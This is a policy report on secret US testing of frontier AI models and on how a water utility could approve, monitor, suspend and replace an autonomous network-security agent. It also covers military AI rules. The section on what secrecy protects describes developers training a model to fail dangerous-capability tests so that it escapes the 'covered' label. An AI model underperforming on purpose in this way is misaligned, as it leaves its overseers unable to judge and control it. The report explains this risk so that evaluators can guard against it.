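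The NSA also has its own interests. Part of its work is collecting foreign intelligence from other countries' systems, and a model that is good at breaking into computers would be useful for that. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency is taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme, and that its deputy director did not say which companies participate. This is a reason for someone else to review the agency's judgement of a model, though it does not show that the agency would misjudge one.

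Developers can't easily provide that check. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers have limited ability to challenge a determination when the record is classified and no standard is defined. A developer told that its model is covered may not learn which tests the model passed, and then couldn't argue that they were the wrong tests.

The first of two proposals from the Federation of American Scientists is that the Department of Defense designate qualified federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. The Federation suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure facilities, trained staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they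 would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

This would help most with technical errors, such as a badly designed test or a model that performed poorly because the testers gave it the wrong tools. It is a less convincing check on the NSA because the agency is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose and pay the reviewers of its own agency's standard. A centre with a different sponsor, such as one of the Department of Energy's laboratories, would reduce that problem if it reviewed a sample of decisions. The centres could also report disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material. The Federation accepts that extra review takes time but considers the delay manageable.

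The other proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the heads of the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would concern a partner's function. For example, a water utility might qualify if it supplies a minimum number of people and can keep the model on a secure machine. A utility that the government turned down could then point to the criterion it believed it had met. Publishing such criteria would reveal little about the benchmark, so this proposal seems easier to adopt than the one for assessors.

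### What outsiders know about the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the voluntary framework was complete, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read.

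Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended White House meetings with industry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several agencies would take part in the government's review, during which the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limited access for employees and detailed logs of who used them. The administration reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to what users will get but leaves less time to fix problems.

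Even the companies have trouble checking these points. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the document, so they have to rely on memory. The final version included no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. Sources also told Axios that it was still unclear who reviews the models and how a company should approach the government. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies outside the meetings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. According to Fortune (2026), much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who was on the list of trusted partners.

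On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no outside oversight. This claim goes further than the order's text, which creates no power to block a release, but outsiders can't tell how voluntary the scheme is in practice.

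Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's reply, a letter of 30 October in which officials withheld all 60 pages they had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that they did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The accompanying index lists a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and a seven-page draft executive order that the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The other 46 pages are 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release.

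The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. In August a White House official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government withheld it partly under an exemption that applies only to classified information. Officials may have classified it in between, or the August remark may have been careless. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it in the documents it reviewed.

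### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer can train a model on a published test, either deliberately or accidentally, by collecting web pages that contain it. Suppose the utility's agent wrongly disconnects one healthy controller in 50. If its training data included 80% of the test cases and it handles those perfectly, it will make only one error in 250 on the test, a fifth of its real error rate.

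A developer may want its model to score low on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid the "covered" label. If the questions are published, the developer could train the model to fail them while leaving the ability largely intact. If the threshold is published, the developer could stop improving the tested skills just below that level and keep improving others.

The questions themselves can also be harmful, because a realistic cyber benchmark may contain working attacks or unpatched weaknesses in real software. Detailed results would show a foreign intelligence service which models are most worth stealing. The government told Protect Democracy that its trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, and a company might reasonably want to keep its customers' names from competitors.

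These reasons support hiding the questions, the detailed results and perhaps the names, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding the procedure. The government could publish how many models it has reviewed, how many it found to be covered, which offices took part, how long each review lasted and how a developer can ask for a second opinion. Developers could not train a model on those facts, and outsiders could use them to notice, for instance, if reviews took 30 days for every model from one company and three days for every model from its rival. Some such secrecy predates the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency and did not include all the leading developers.

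### NIST's platform for tests on unreleased data

In July, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps the questions secret but publishes the scores. An organisation gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the data in a closed environment. The organisation learns how well leading models do its task, and developers learn how their models compare with others. Developers can't train on the test because they never see the data.

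In its road map, NIST promises a public leaderboard listing each model's name, dataset, task, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty. Outsiders still can't inspect the questions, so a badly labelled dataset could go unnoticed. But they know what the test is for and who ran it, and NIST neither builds the models nor supplies all the data, whereas the public has none of these assurances about the order's benchmark.

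AITE is still very small. It opened with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and with results from one model. NIST hopes for hundreds of tasks eventually, but has set no dates and will accept only a few additions in the first phase. NIST plans to make AITE secure enough for controlled unclassified information, which is government data that is sensitive but not classified, so classified data would need another host.

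Scores can also leak information about secret questions. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a random error of about one point, the highest-scoring version will appear nearly two points better than it is. NIST can prevent this by limiting resubmissions or by keeping some of the data for a final test.

The water utility could eventually offer AITE a year of labelled network records, if NIST accepted them and the security proved good enough. Without showing the records to any vendor, the utility would learn whether other models are better than its own agent at telling a report server from a pump controller. A direct comparison would require the agent's vendor to submit the agent, and the utility would benefit from knowing about a refusal before the contract came up for renewal. But records, like shadow running, can't show how one mistake leads to the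 next, so the utility would still have to bring an assessor to its copied network.

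## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a system

Suppose an independent assessor has regraded the utility's records and agrees that the agent made 299 pump-controller requests without a dangerous error. The manager still wants to drop the approval step at one station. Someone has to compare the remaining risk with the limit, decide whether to allow the change, and take responsibility if it goes wrong.

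### The approval decision

The decision should belong to a named official who has the power to refuse and gains nothing from approving. At the utility, this could be the general manager, who is responsible for the whole water supply, but not the manager who asked for the change. The official can accept the residual risk, restrict the use until the risk is acceptable, or refuse.

Given the utility's figures, the official could reasonably let the agent act alone at one station and refuse to let it do so at all 12. The 299 clean requests suggest that the agent would make at most one dangerous error a year if it acted alone at all 12 stations. A district-wide loss of pressure could then happen as often as once in 1,000 years, which is exactly the limit and leaves no margin if the estimate is too optimistic. If the agent acts alone at one station, with about a twelfth of the requests, the risk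 there is probably no more than once in 12,000 years.

The written approval should identify the version of the agent, the station, the estimated risk, the limit and any conditions. It should also expire, perhaps after a year, so that the agent doesn't keep its authority just because nobody has reviewed it.

The AI RMF does not grant or refuse permission to deploy a system. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, complains that it yields "risk narratives and mitigation plans, but not a deployment license". The framework has no equivalent of the certificate of airworthiness that an aircraft needs before it flies, so a hospital could follow all of it and still not know whether its AI system was safe enough to use.

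NIST designed the framework to inform deployment decisions and left organisations to make them. Manage 1.1 calls for an organisation to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed, and the residual-risk test in Measure 2.6 provides a standard for that decision. This answers the complaint about NIST's intentions, but the complaint about results remains because an organisation with no stated limit could satisfy Manage 1.1 by writing "yes". The utility can fix this itself by setting a limit and naming an official.

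Saparning would instead score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. The deployment would need to reach a threshold on every score, so high accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. Regulators could also approve a deployment with conditions and revoke the approval later. The rule about thresholds is sensible, but the scheme depends on standard tests that mostly do not exist yet. The formula also needs correcting. It defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so as written, a deployment could fail for being too safe. (Saparning presumably means the scale to run the other way.)

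### A safety case for one station

The official needs the evidence in a form that is easy to challenge, such as a safety case. This is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The author starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The author also explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why they together justify the main one.

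The utility's main claim could be that the agent, by disconnecting the pump controller at this one station without approval, will cause the district to lose pressure no more than once in 1,000 years.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At most one pump-controller request in 100 is a dangerous error | 299 requests without one, regraded by the assessor | An attack unlike any in the records, or a new version of the agent |
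| Operators and the backup valve together stop 999 dangerous errors in 1,000 | Drills in which the agent's display is wrong, and tests of the valve | A single cause that defeats both, such as maintenance on the valve |
| The agent cannot go on to cut off a second station | An engineer tried to do so from the agent's account, and the network equipment blocked it | A change to the network equipment |
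| The utility will notice if any of these claims stops being true | Weekly review of disconnections, and a rule for suspending the agent | Too many disconnections that reviewers cannot classify |

The figure of once in 12,000 years comes from the first two claims. The third claim is needed because that figure does not account for runs of errors, and the fourth is needed because the evidence describes the past.

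Writing the case this way exposes a weak point in the second claim, which assumes that the valve fails one time in 100. The utility would need 299 successful tests to support that figure as firmly as the agent's. Testing each of its 12 valves once a year, it would take 25 years to complete them; testing monthly, it would take about two. Until then, the utility is relying on the manufacturer's word for the figure, and the official should know that before signing.

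### How safety cases fail

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined in his independent report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

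In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes the safety case bought for the Nimrod aircraft. The aircraft's original manufacturers wrote it without involving anyone at the Nimrod's home base, where few people knew it existed. It left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed a Nimrod, but officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

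According to the summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. Yet the aircraft's fuel and hot pipe had been close together for decades before the fire. The utility could easily make the same mistake with an agent that has worked for three years without an accident.

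Haddon-Cave lists a dozen common failings in safety cases. Authors bury catastrophic dangers among trivial ones, write at great length in obscure language, and leave the finished document unused. Auditors check that the procedure was correct but not whether the argument is sound. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints. They continue in the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which recommends that safety cases again become documents for operators' own use instead of paperwork for a regulator.

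Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree of claims, which can mislead both readers and authors. Haddon-Cave has seen some trees that were yards long, and a reader may mistake a large tree for a strong argument. The top box usually states that the system is safe, which tempts the author to look only for evidence that supports that claim.

The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short and writing them in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. At the utility, the night-shift operators might point out that they often silence low-pressure alarms while a crew is working on a valve, a practice an outside consultant could miss.

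But in-house authors have their own blind spots. Haddon-Cave also repeats a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York that a safety case needs someone skilled enough to challenge it as well as someone to write it. The utility's staff could therefore fill in the first two columns of the table and ask the assessor to fill in the third. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and neither he nor Kelly wants to abolish them.

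### Authorisation to operate

NIST has another framework with a very similar name, and this one does include a decision on whether to authorise a system. The *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) is the current edition of a security and privacy process that US federal agencies generally follow for their computer systems. Its seven steps are prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. An agency rates how much harm a breach would do, selects safeguards from a NIST catalogue of security controls, puts them in place and has assessors check them. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

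At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the chief information officer is the official who authorises systems. Rise8, a software company, lists denial among the possible decisions. According to NIST, a system needs a valid authorisation to start operating and to continue. ISC2's *Importance of Correctly Scoping Your Systems* (2021) adds that the official may revoke an authorisation or repeat the authorisation process after new vulnerabilities, problems found in monitoring, or significant changes.

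The utility could copy this arrangement, in which a named official has the power to refuse approval. But the process covers security and privacy, so an agent could pass every check, resist every attacker and still disconnect a healthy pump controller because it mistook it for an infected one.

Two projects extend the process to AI. MITRE, a non-profit that runs federal research centres, published the first, *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025. *SAFE-AI* identifies 100 controls in NIST's catalogue that AI may affect. It matches threats, such as a poisoned model, to controls for four parts of a system: its environment, software platform, model and data. It also gives assessors interview questions and a description of the risk that remains, such as the chance that even careful monitoring and testing will miss a poisoned model.

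SAFE-AI adds to the prepare, select and assess steps and leaves the authorise and monitor steps largely unchanged. It also excludes reliability from its scope, so an official who used it would have much better evidence about attacks on the agent but would still need to get the agent's error rate from another source.

NIST's own extension is a set of overlays, which adapt the control catalogue to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a NIST project page, lists five planned uses, including single AI agents and groups of agents. The project took its present name in October 2026, after the executive order on terminology. Its most recent draft was still an outline from January, in which NIST (2026) planned to publish the first two volumes for comment by June and finish the series in 2027, with the volume on agents last.

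The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when machinery will break. It assumes that a security breach would do only moderate harm, which probably understates the risk for a network that controls a town's water, though NIST plans to revisit the assumption. The utility could immediately use the proposed control on quality metrics, under which an organisation should not deploy a model that misses the organisation's own standards. If the utility included its limit on dangerous errors in those standards, the security process would cover the agent's ordinary mistakes as well.

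### What monitoring lacks

An approval is reliable only if the organisation can notice when the facts behind it change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 200 people at three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It reports agreement that organisations should monitor AI after deployment, but few established methods for doing it.

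Participants lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. Many organisations have no baseline for normal performance and no threshold for acting on departures from it. They may also lack ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to judge the system against. These answers can be late, expensive or never available. When someone notices an anomaly, it is often unclear who should respond and how.

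Sharing of incident information is also weak. Incident databases use different criteria, companies have little incentive to report, and much of what people know comes from cases that made the news. Workshop participants could not agree on how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The literature does not settle what should trigger a new evaluation.

Rao and colleagues document these problems without ranking or solving them, and a workshop cannot show how common each one is. A system with one narrow job can avoid several of them. The utility's baseline is its accepted error rate, and staff can get the correct answers from its weekly review, except for the 98 disconnections a year that nobody can classify. The utility still needs a threshold and a plan for when the agent crosses it.

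### Monitoring on a closed network

One workshop participant asked how to monitor a system in an "air-gapped, secure environment", meaning one with no connection to other networks. Rao and colleagues record no answer. The utility faces at least three difficulties that an online customer would not.

The vendor receives no live data and learns only what the utility tells it, so the utility's own engineers have to find patterns in the errors. A company that runs its model online can compare data from thousands of customers and may notice a new kind of error before any of them does.

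Updates also arrive late. Suppose the vendor discovers on 1 March that the agent misreads one brand of pump controller. Online customers get a correction that night. The utility waits two days for a courier, spends a day scanning the disc for malware and then runs its 14-day test, so it installs the correction around 18 March. The contract should require the vendor to phone a named person as soon as it confirms a fault. The utility can then remove that brand from the list of machines the agent may disconnect, which takes minutes and needs no new software.

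Finally, the utility often cannot share its incident reports, because a useful report would include the confidential logs, but the vendor can't easily correct a fault it can't reproduce. One solution is to rebuild the incident on the disguised copy of the network that the utility could send to outside laboratories. If the agent makes the same mistake there, the utility can send the copy to the vendor. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something the engineers removed, which narrows the search.

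Sending the agent itself back to the vendor may also be unsafe. Kressel and colleagues advise that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat the model as sensitive, because someone might extract the information by questioning it. If the agent learned from the utility's traffic, the vendor could be unable to inspect its own product. The utility can avoid this by not letting the agent learn on site.

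One advantage of isolation is that the utility's agent cannot change without someone at the utility knowing, so a sudden rise in errors points to the network, the staff or an intruder. Organisations with online products, by contrast, told NIST that they struggle to keep up with rapid releases from vendors.

### A trigger for suspension

The utility already withdraws the agent's power to act alone after sudden warning signs, such as requests at two stations within an hour. Detecting a slow decline requires counting errors over a longer period. At the accepted rate, the agent makes about one dangerous error a year across all 12 stations, including wrong requests that operators refuse. Because errors come at random, some years will have two or three even if nothing has changed.

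If errors are independent and average one a year, the chance of exactly k errors in a year is e^(−1) ÷ k!, by the Poisson formula. The chance of four or more is therefore:

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019

A rule that suspends the agent at four dangerous errors in a year would therefore give a false alarm in about 2% of years. The utility also needs to know how quickly the rule would detect a real decline. If the error rate rose tenfold, to ten a year, the fourth error would occur after an average of 4 ÷ 10 of a year, or nearly five months.

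| Suspend the agent after | Years with a false alarm at the accepted rate | Average delay after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dangerous errors in a year | 26% | 2.4 months |
| 3 dangerous errors in a year | 8% | 3.6 months |
| 4 dangerous errors in a year | 2% | 4.8 months |
| 7 wrong disconnections or requests of any kind in a month | 2% | 13 days |

These percentages apply to calendar years. Four errors between October and March would not trip a count that restarts each January, so the utility should look back over the previous twelve months whenever an error occurs. This raises the false alarm rate to about 5% a year.

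Five months is a long time to run an agent that makes dangerous errors at ten times the rate the utility agreed to. By then it has made four of them, with about a 1 in 250 chance that one has cut off a district's water. Lowering the trigger to two errors would halve the delay, but the utility would then suspend a sound agent about one year in four.

The last row of the table does much better because it includes near misses. Only about one wrong disconnection in twenty is dangerous, but the harmless ones often have the same cause. At the accepted rate, the agent makes about 20 wrong decisions of all kinds a year, and seven or more in one month would be unusual. If the rate rose tenfold at the start of a month, to 200 a year, the seventh would come after about 13 days. By then the agent would have made, on average, only a third of a dangerous error. The utility must therefore count near misses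 as well as dangerous errors.

The Nimrod fleet also had near misses. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused no alarm, and in the review, *XV230 Chapter 13* lists the lack of monitoring for trends in leaks among the signs that management was not attentive enough to safety.

Even the monthly count could fail in several ways. It would miss a fault that affects only pump controllers, because errors on report servers would not increase, so the utility should keep the yearly trigger too. It would also often miss smaller changes. If the error rate only doubled, the monthly trigger would have about an even chance of going off within a year. The 98 unclear cases average about eight a month, which is above the trigger. Reviewers who counted these as errors would suspend the agent most months, but ignoring them could hide a real rise. The utility therefore has to improve its logging before it relies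 on the monthly trigger.

A reviewer who knows that one more error will suspend the agent may be tempted to call the next error unclear. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent should grade doubtful cases without knowing the current error count.

Any shift supervisor should be able to suspend the agent, but only the official who approved it should be able to reinstate it. The utility has to write this rule itself, although federal agencies have a duty to stop some non-compliant uses and military buyers may bar vendors from disabling their systems. The official should wait until engineers have found the cause and tested a remedy. The official should not reinstate the agent just because old errors have dropped out of the twelve-month count, since that lowers the count without fixing the cause.

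### When an update needs fresh approval

According to ISC2, a significant change can lead to a new authorisation. With AI, it is hard to judge how significant a change is from its size. NIST warns in its outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and Kressel and colleagues note that the effect of a revised model may not be obvious at first.

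The utility can instead ask whether a change undermines any claim in the safety case. On that basis, these would need fresh approval:

- a new or retrained model, or new instructions for the existing one
- a new permission, or a longer list of machines that the agent may disconnect
- a new brand of pump controller, even though the agent itself is the same
- a change to a safeguard, such as fewer operators at night

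A new typeface on the control-room display would not, provided that engineers confirm the model file is identical.

The new version needs its own evidence before it can be approved, but the utility need not wait another three years to collect it. It can replay its recorded network traffic to the new version and grade every pump-controller request the new version makes. If there are at least 299 requests and none is a dangerous error, the evidence for the new version is about as strong as it was for the old one. Because the network is closed, the vendor has never seen these records and can't have trained the model on them. Engineers must replay all the traffic, including the hours when the old version did nothing, because the new version may flag intruders where the old one flagged none. A replay misses the same problems as shadow running, so the 14-day test on the copied network is still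 necessary.

Twelve updates a year would occupy the copied network for 168 days, whereas four would occupy it for 56. The utility might therefore limit routine updates to one a quarter.

An urgent security patch needs a quicker approval process. The utility could install it the same day and limit the agent to raising alarms until the test is complete and the official has approved the new version. This would protect the utility immediately but give its analysts some extra work.

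### Keeping a manual fallback in working order

Suspension is safe only if people can do the agent's job without it. A utility that has laid off its analysts will find reasons to keep a faulty agent running, even if it chose the trigger for suspension carefully. NIST expects organisations to be able to switch a system off, but its AI RMF doesn't specify how well the substitute must perform.

The utility can estimate this from the agent's workload of five or six disconnections a day. If each decision takes an analyst an hour, the work fills less than one working day, but the events can happen at any hour. Covering every hour of the week takes about five people. A cheaper plan is to have one analyst on duty by day and another on call at night, with the suspended agent still raising alarms. That plan fails if an intruder has taken over the agent, so staff must also be able to work from the original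 network records with the agent completely off.

An attack is harder to cover. If 30 machines look suspicious within an hour, one analyst would need 30 hours to examine them, so the fallback during an attack has to be simpler than the agent's normal job. For example, the utility could cut the link between the control room and all 12 stations, leave the pumps at their last safe settings and send a person to each station. It would need 12 people who know how to run a pump by hand and have working keys to the stations.

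Scheduled shifts without the agent help preserve analysts' skills, but staff can prepare for them. Twice a year, the utility could also turn the agent off for 48 hours without warning the shift, plant ten harmless signs of an intruder, and record how many the analysts find and how long they take. If they do badly, the utility should not give the agent authority at another station until they pass, because expanding its use would make the utility more dependent on it when staff are becoming less able to work without it.

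The same preparation also helps when the utility retires the agent for good. The utility should first run the replacement beside the agent for a while. Engineers should then cancel the agent's accounts, remove its connection to the network equipment and keep the logs in case a later investigation needs them. If the model has learned from the utility's traffic, they should also destroy every copy of it, including those on the test network.

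## Applying the process to military and intelligence systems

The water utility can spend two weeks testing an update and let an assessor read its logs. A military unit at war may be unable to do either, although its errors can kill many more people. Secrecy and time pressure also make each other worse. A commander in a hurry may skip a check, and if the records are secret, outsiders may never find out.

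### Fast decisions and hidden errors

According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. If an analyst needed three hours to check one target, checking 1,000 in a day would take 125 analysts on duty around the clock. With ten on duty, each target would get about 14 minutes.

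Drones add to the pressure to deploy autonomous systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that a single attack by a small drone in Ukraine can require three to six people, and that most drones fail if jamming cuts the link to their operator. A drone that found its own target would need fewer people and no link. CSIS argues that waiting also carries a risk, because Russia is already testing autonomous systems in combat and learning from the results.

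Under a Pentagon memo of 30 November, a new command for drones and robots should start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Staff working to such a tight deadline have a reason to see a failed test as a delay.

Errors in intelligence work can be hard to notice. Suppose an agency uses a program to screen a million people, ten of whom are threats. If the program flags nine of the ten and 1% of everyone else, it flags about 10,000 people, and only about one in 1,100 of them is a threat. Someone who loses a visa as a result may never learn why, and so may never make the complaint that would expose the mistake.

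### The rules before June 2026

The civilian rules in M-25-21 exclude national security systems. In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) filled much of that gap. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the detailed rules.

The framework banned nine kinds of use. Some bans concerned the purpose, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech, while others were closer to conditions:

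- An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing, and only under trained people who were responsible for the estimates.
- It could not issue an intelligence report based solely on AI without warning the reader.
- It could not remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

A second list contained high-impact uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action. For these uses, agencies had to compare the AI with alternatives, document how it might fail, test it in a realistic context, train its operators, guard against overreliance and monitor the results. Agencies could not use the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks.

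The framework set no numerical limit on risk, and it required an independent evaluation only where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year at a time if following it would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to tell the president's national security adviser within three days. The public would learn only the number of waivers, so it could not tell whether they concerned payroll or targeting.

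Agencies had to start following the practices in April 2025. Little more than a year later, President Trump rescinded them.

### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

The replacement is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and ensure the systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. The memorandum forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, but it does not list high-impact uses or set minimum practices. Most of the detail was to follow in other documents.

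| Document | Who must produce it | Due | Public in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Pentagon | 3 September 2026 | No update appears to be public; the latest known version dates from January 2023 |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget | 3 September 2026 | No confirmed public version |
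| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence and NSA | 3 October 2026 | No confirmed public version |
| Standard TEVV methods | Pentagon, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 | No confirmed public version |

An agency may have met its deadline even if no document is public, because White House officials review the strategy and the TEVV methods before publication, and the methods may be classified. A classified annex to the memorandum was also due on 3 September. The missing directive is better evidence of delay, because the Pentagon cleared the 2023 version for public release.

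The NSA's director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers and also has a large say in how agencies test national-security AI. An error in the NSA's approach to testing could affect both programmes.

Some rules remain despite the gap. NSPM-11 directs agencies to revise their own policies after the new guidance arrives, so older internal rules may still apply. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the defence act for 2026 also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, and a president can't rescind a statute by memorandum.

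### Three readings of the change

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, considers the change a loss of protection. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it argues that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights without telling agencies how to protect them, and that nothing in it replaces the 2024 framework.

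That was accurate in June, but the governance policy could restore some of what agencies lost. Under NSPM-11, the policy should be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, which has a high-impact category and seven minimum practices. However, M-25-21 has no equivalent of the nine bans, and the word "appropriate" gives the drafters a lot of discretion.

EPIC also objects that one passage mentions the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", even though many noncitizens have the same rights. The legal effect may be small, since NSPM-11 also requires respect for the Constitution. But an analyst who reads only the sentence about citizens could conclude that a permanent resident's data needs less care.

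Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations are more favourable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wants Congress to put the memorandum's main parts into law. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, sees more continuity than change in the policy, especially in its emphasis on human responsibility, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

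Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, even finds new restraint in NSPM-11. Both Klare and EPIC can be right, because Klare compares it with Trump's own 2025 directives, which mainly removed rules, while EPIC compares it with Biden's framework. For someone applying the process in this field, the practical difference is that agencies used to have a published minimum and now have general aims, at least until the governance policy appears.

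### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense has had rules for autonomous weapons since 2012. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

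An autonomous weapon normally needs two approvals, one before formal development and one before the military puts it into use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The research chief joins them for the first decision, and the acquisition chief for the second.

Before development, these officials check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get input from an operator. The officials also check how the design deals with risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before use, they need test results from realistic conditions, including enemy action, and evidence that engineers can reprogram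 the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also check that operators are adequately trained, a monitoring system is in place, and the legal review is complete.

After approval, engineers must test changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review if a change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures takes it outside its earlier approval. The utility's rule for updates is similar because it depends on whether a change undermines the safety case.

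The directive is weakest on risk tolerance. It calls for reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", which it distinguishes from the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing. The research chief is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no number. If a drone gets through 60 realistic trials without an unintended attack, the 3 ÷ n rule puts its rate of such attacks probably below 5%, so 200 uses could plausibly include ten. Officials could cite the directive either to accept that risk over an empty desert or to refuse it.

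All of these officials work for the Pentagon. The best internal check is probably its operational test office, which evaluates the larger programmes. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review:

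- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attack, and that target only equipment
- supervised systems that defend deployed drones in the same way
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The exemptions for defensive systems make sense when a missile is seconds away, although a supervised system could still fire at a friendly aircraft by mistake. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for any autonomous weapon. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver, but as worded, the waiver doesn't cover the separate testing rules.

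### The dispute over definitions

Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, and the directive's text supports this reading. A commander could exercise the "appropriate" judgement it requires by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Officials and critics still often describe the directive as requiring a human in the loop. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

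A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous on paper, and avoids the senior review, even if its operator approves every target that a program suggests without examining any. Before accepting that label, reviewers should therefore check how often operators reject suggested targets.

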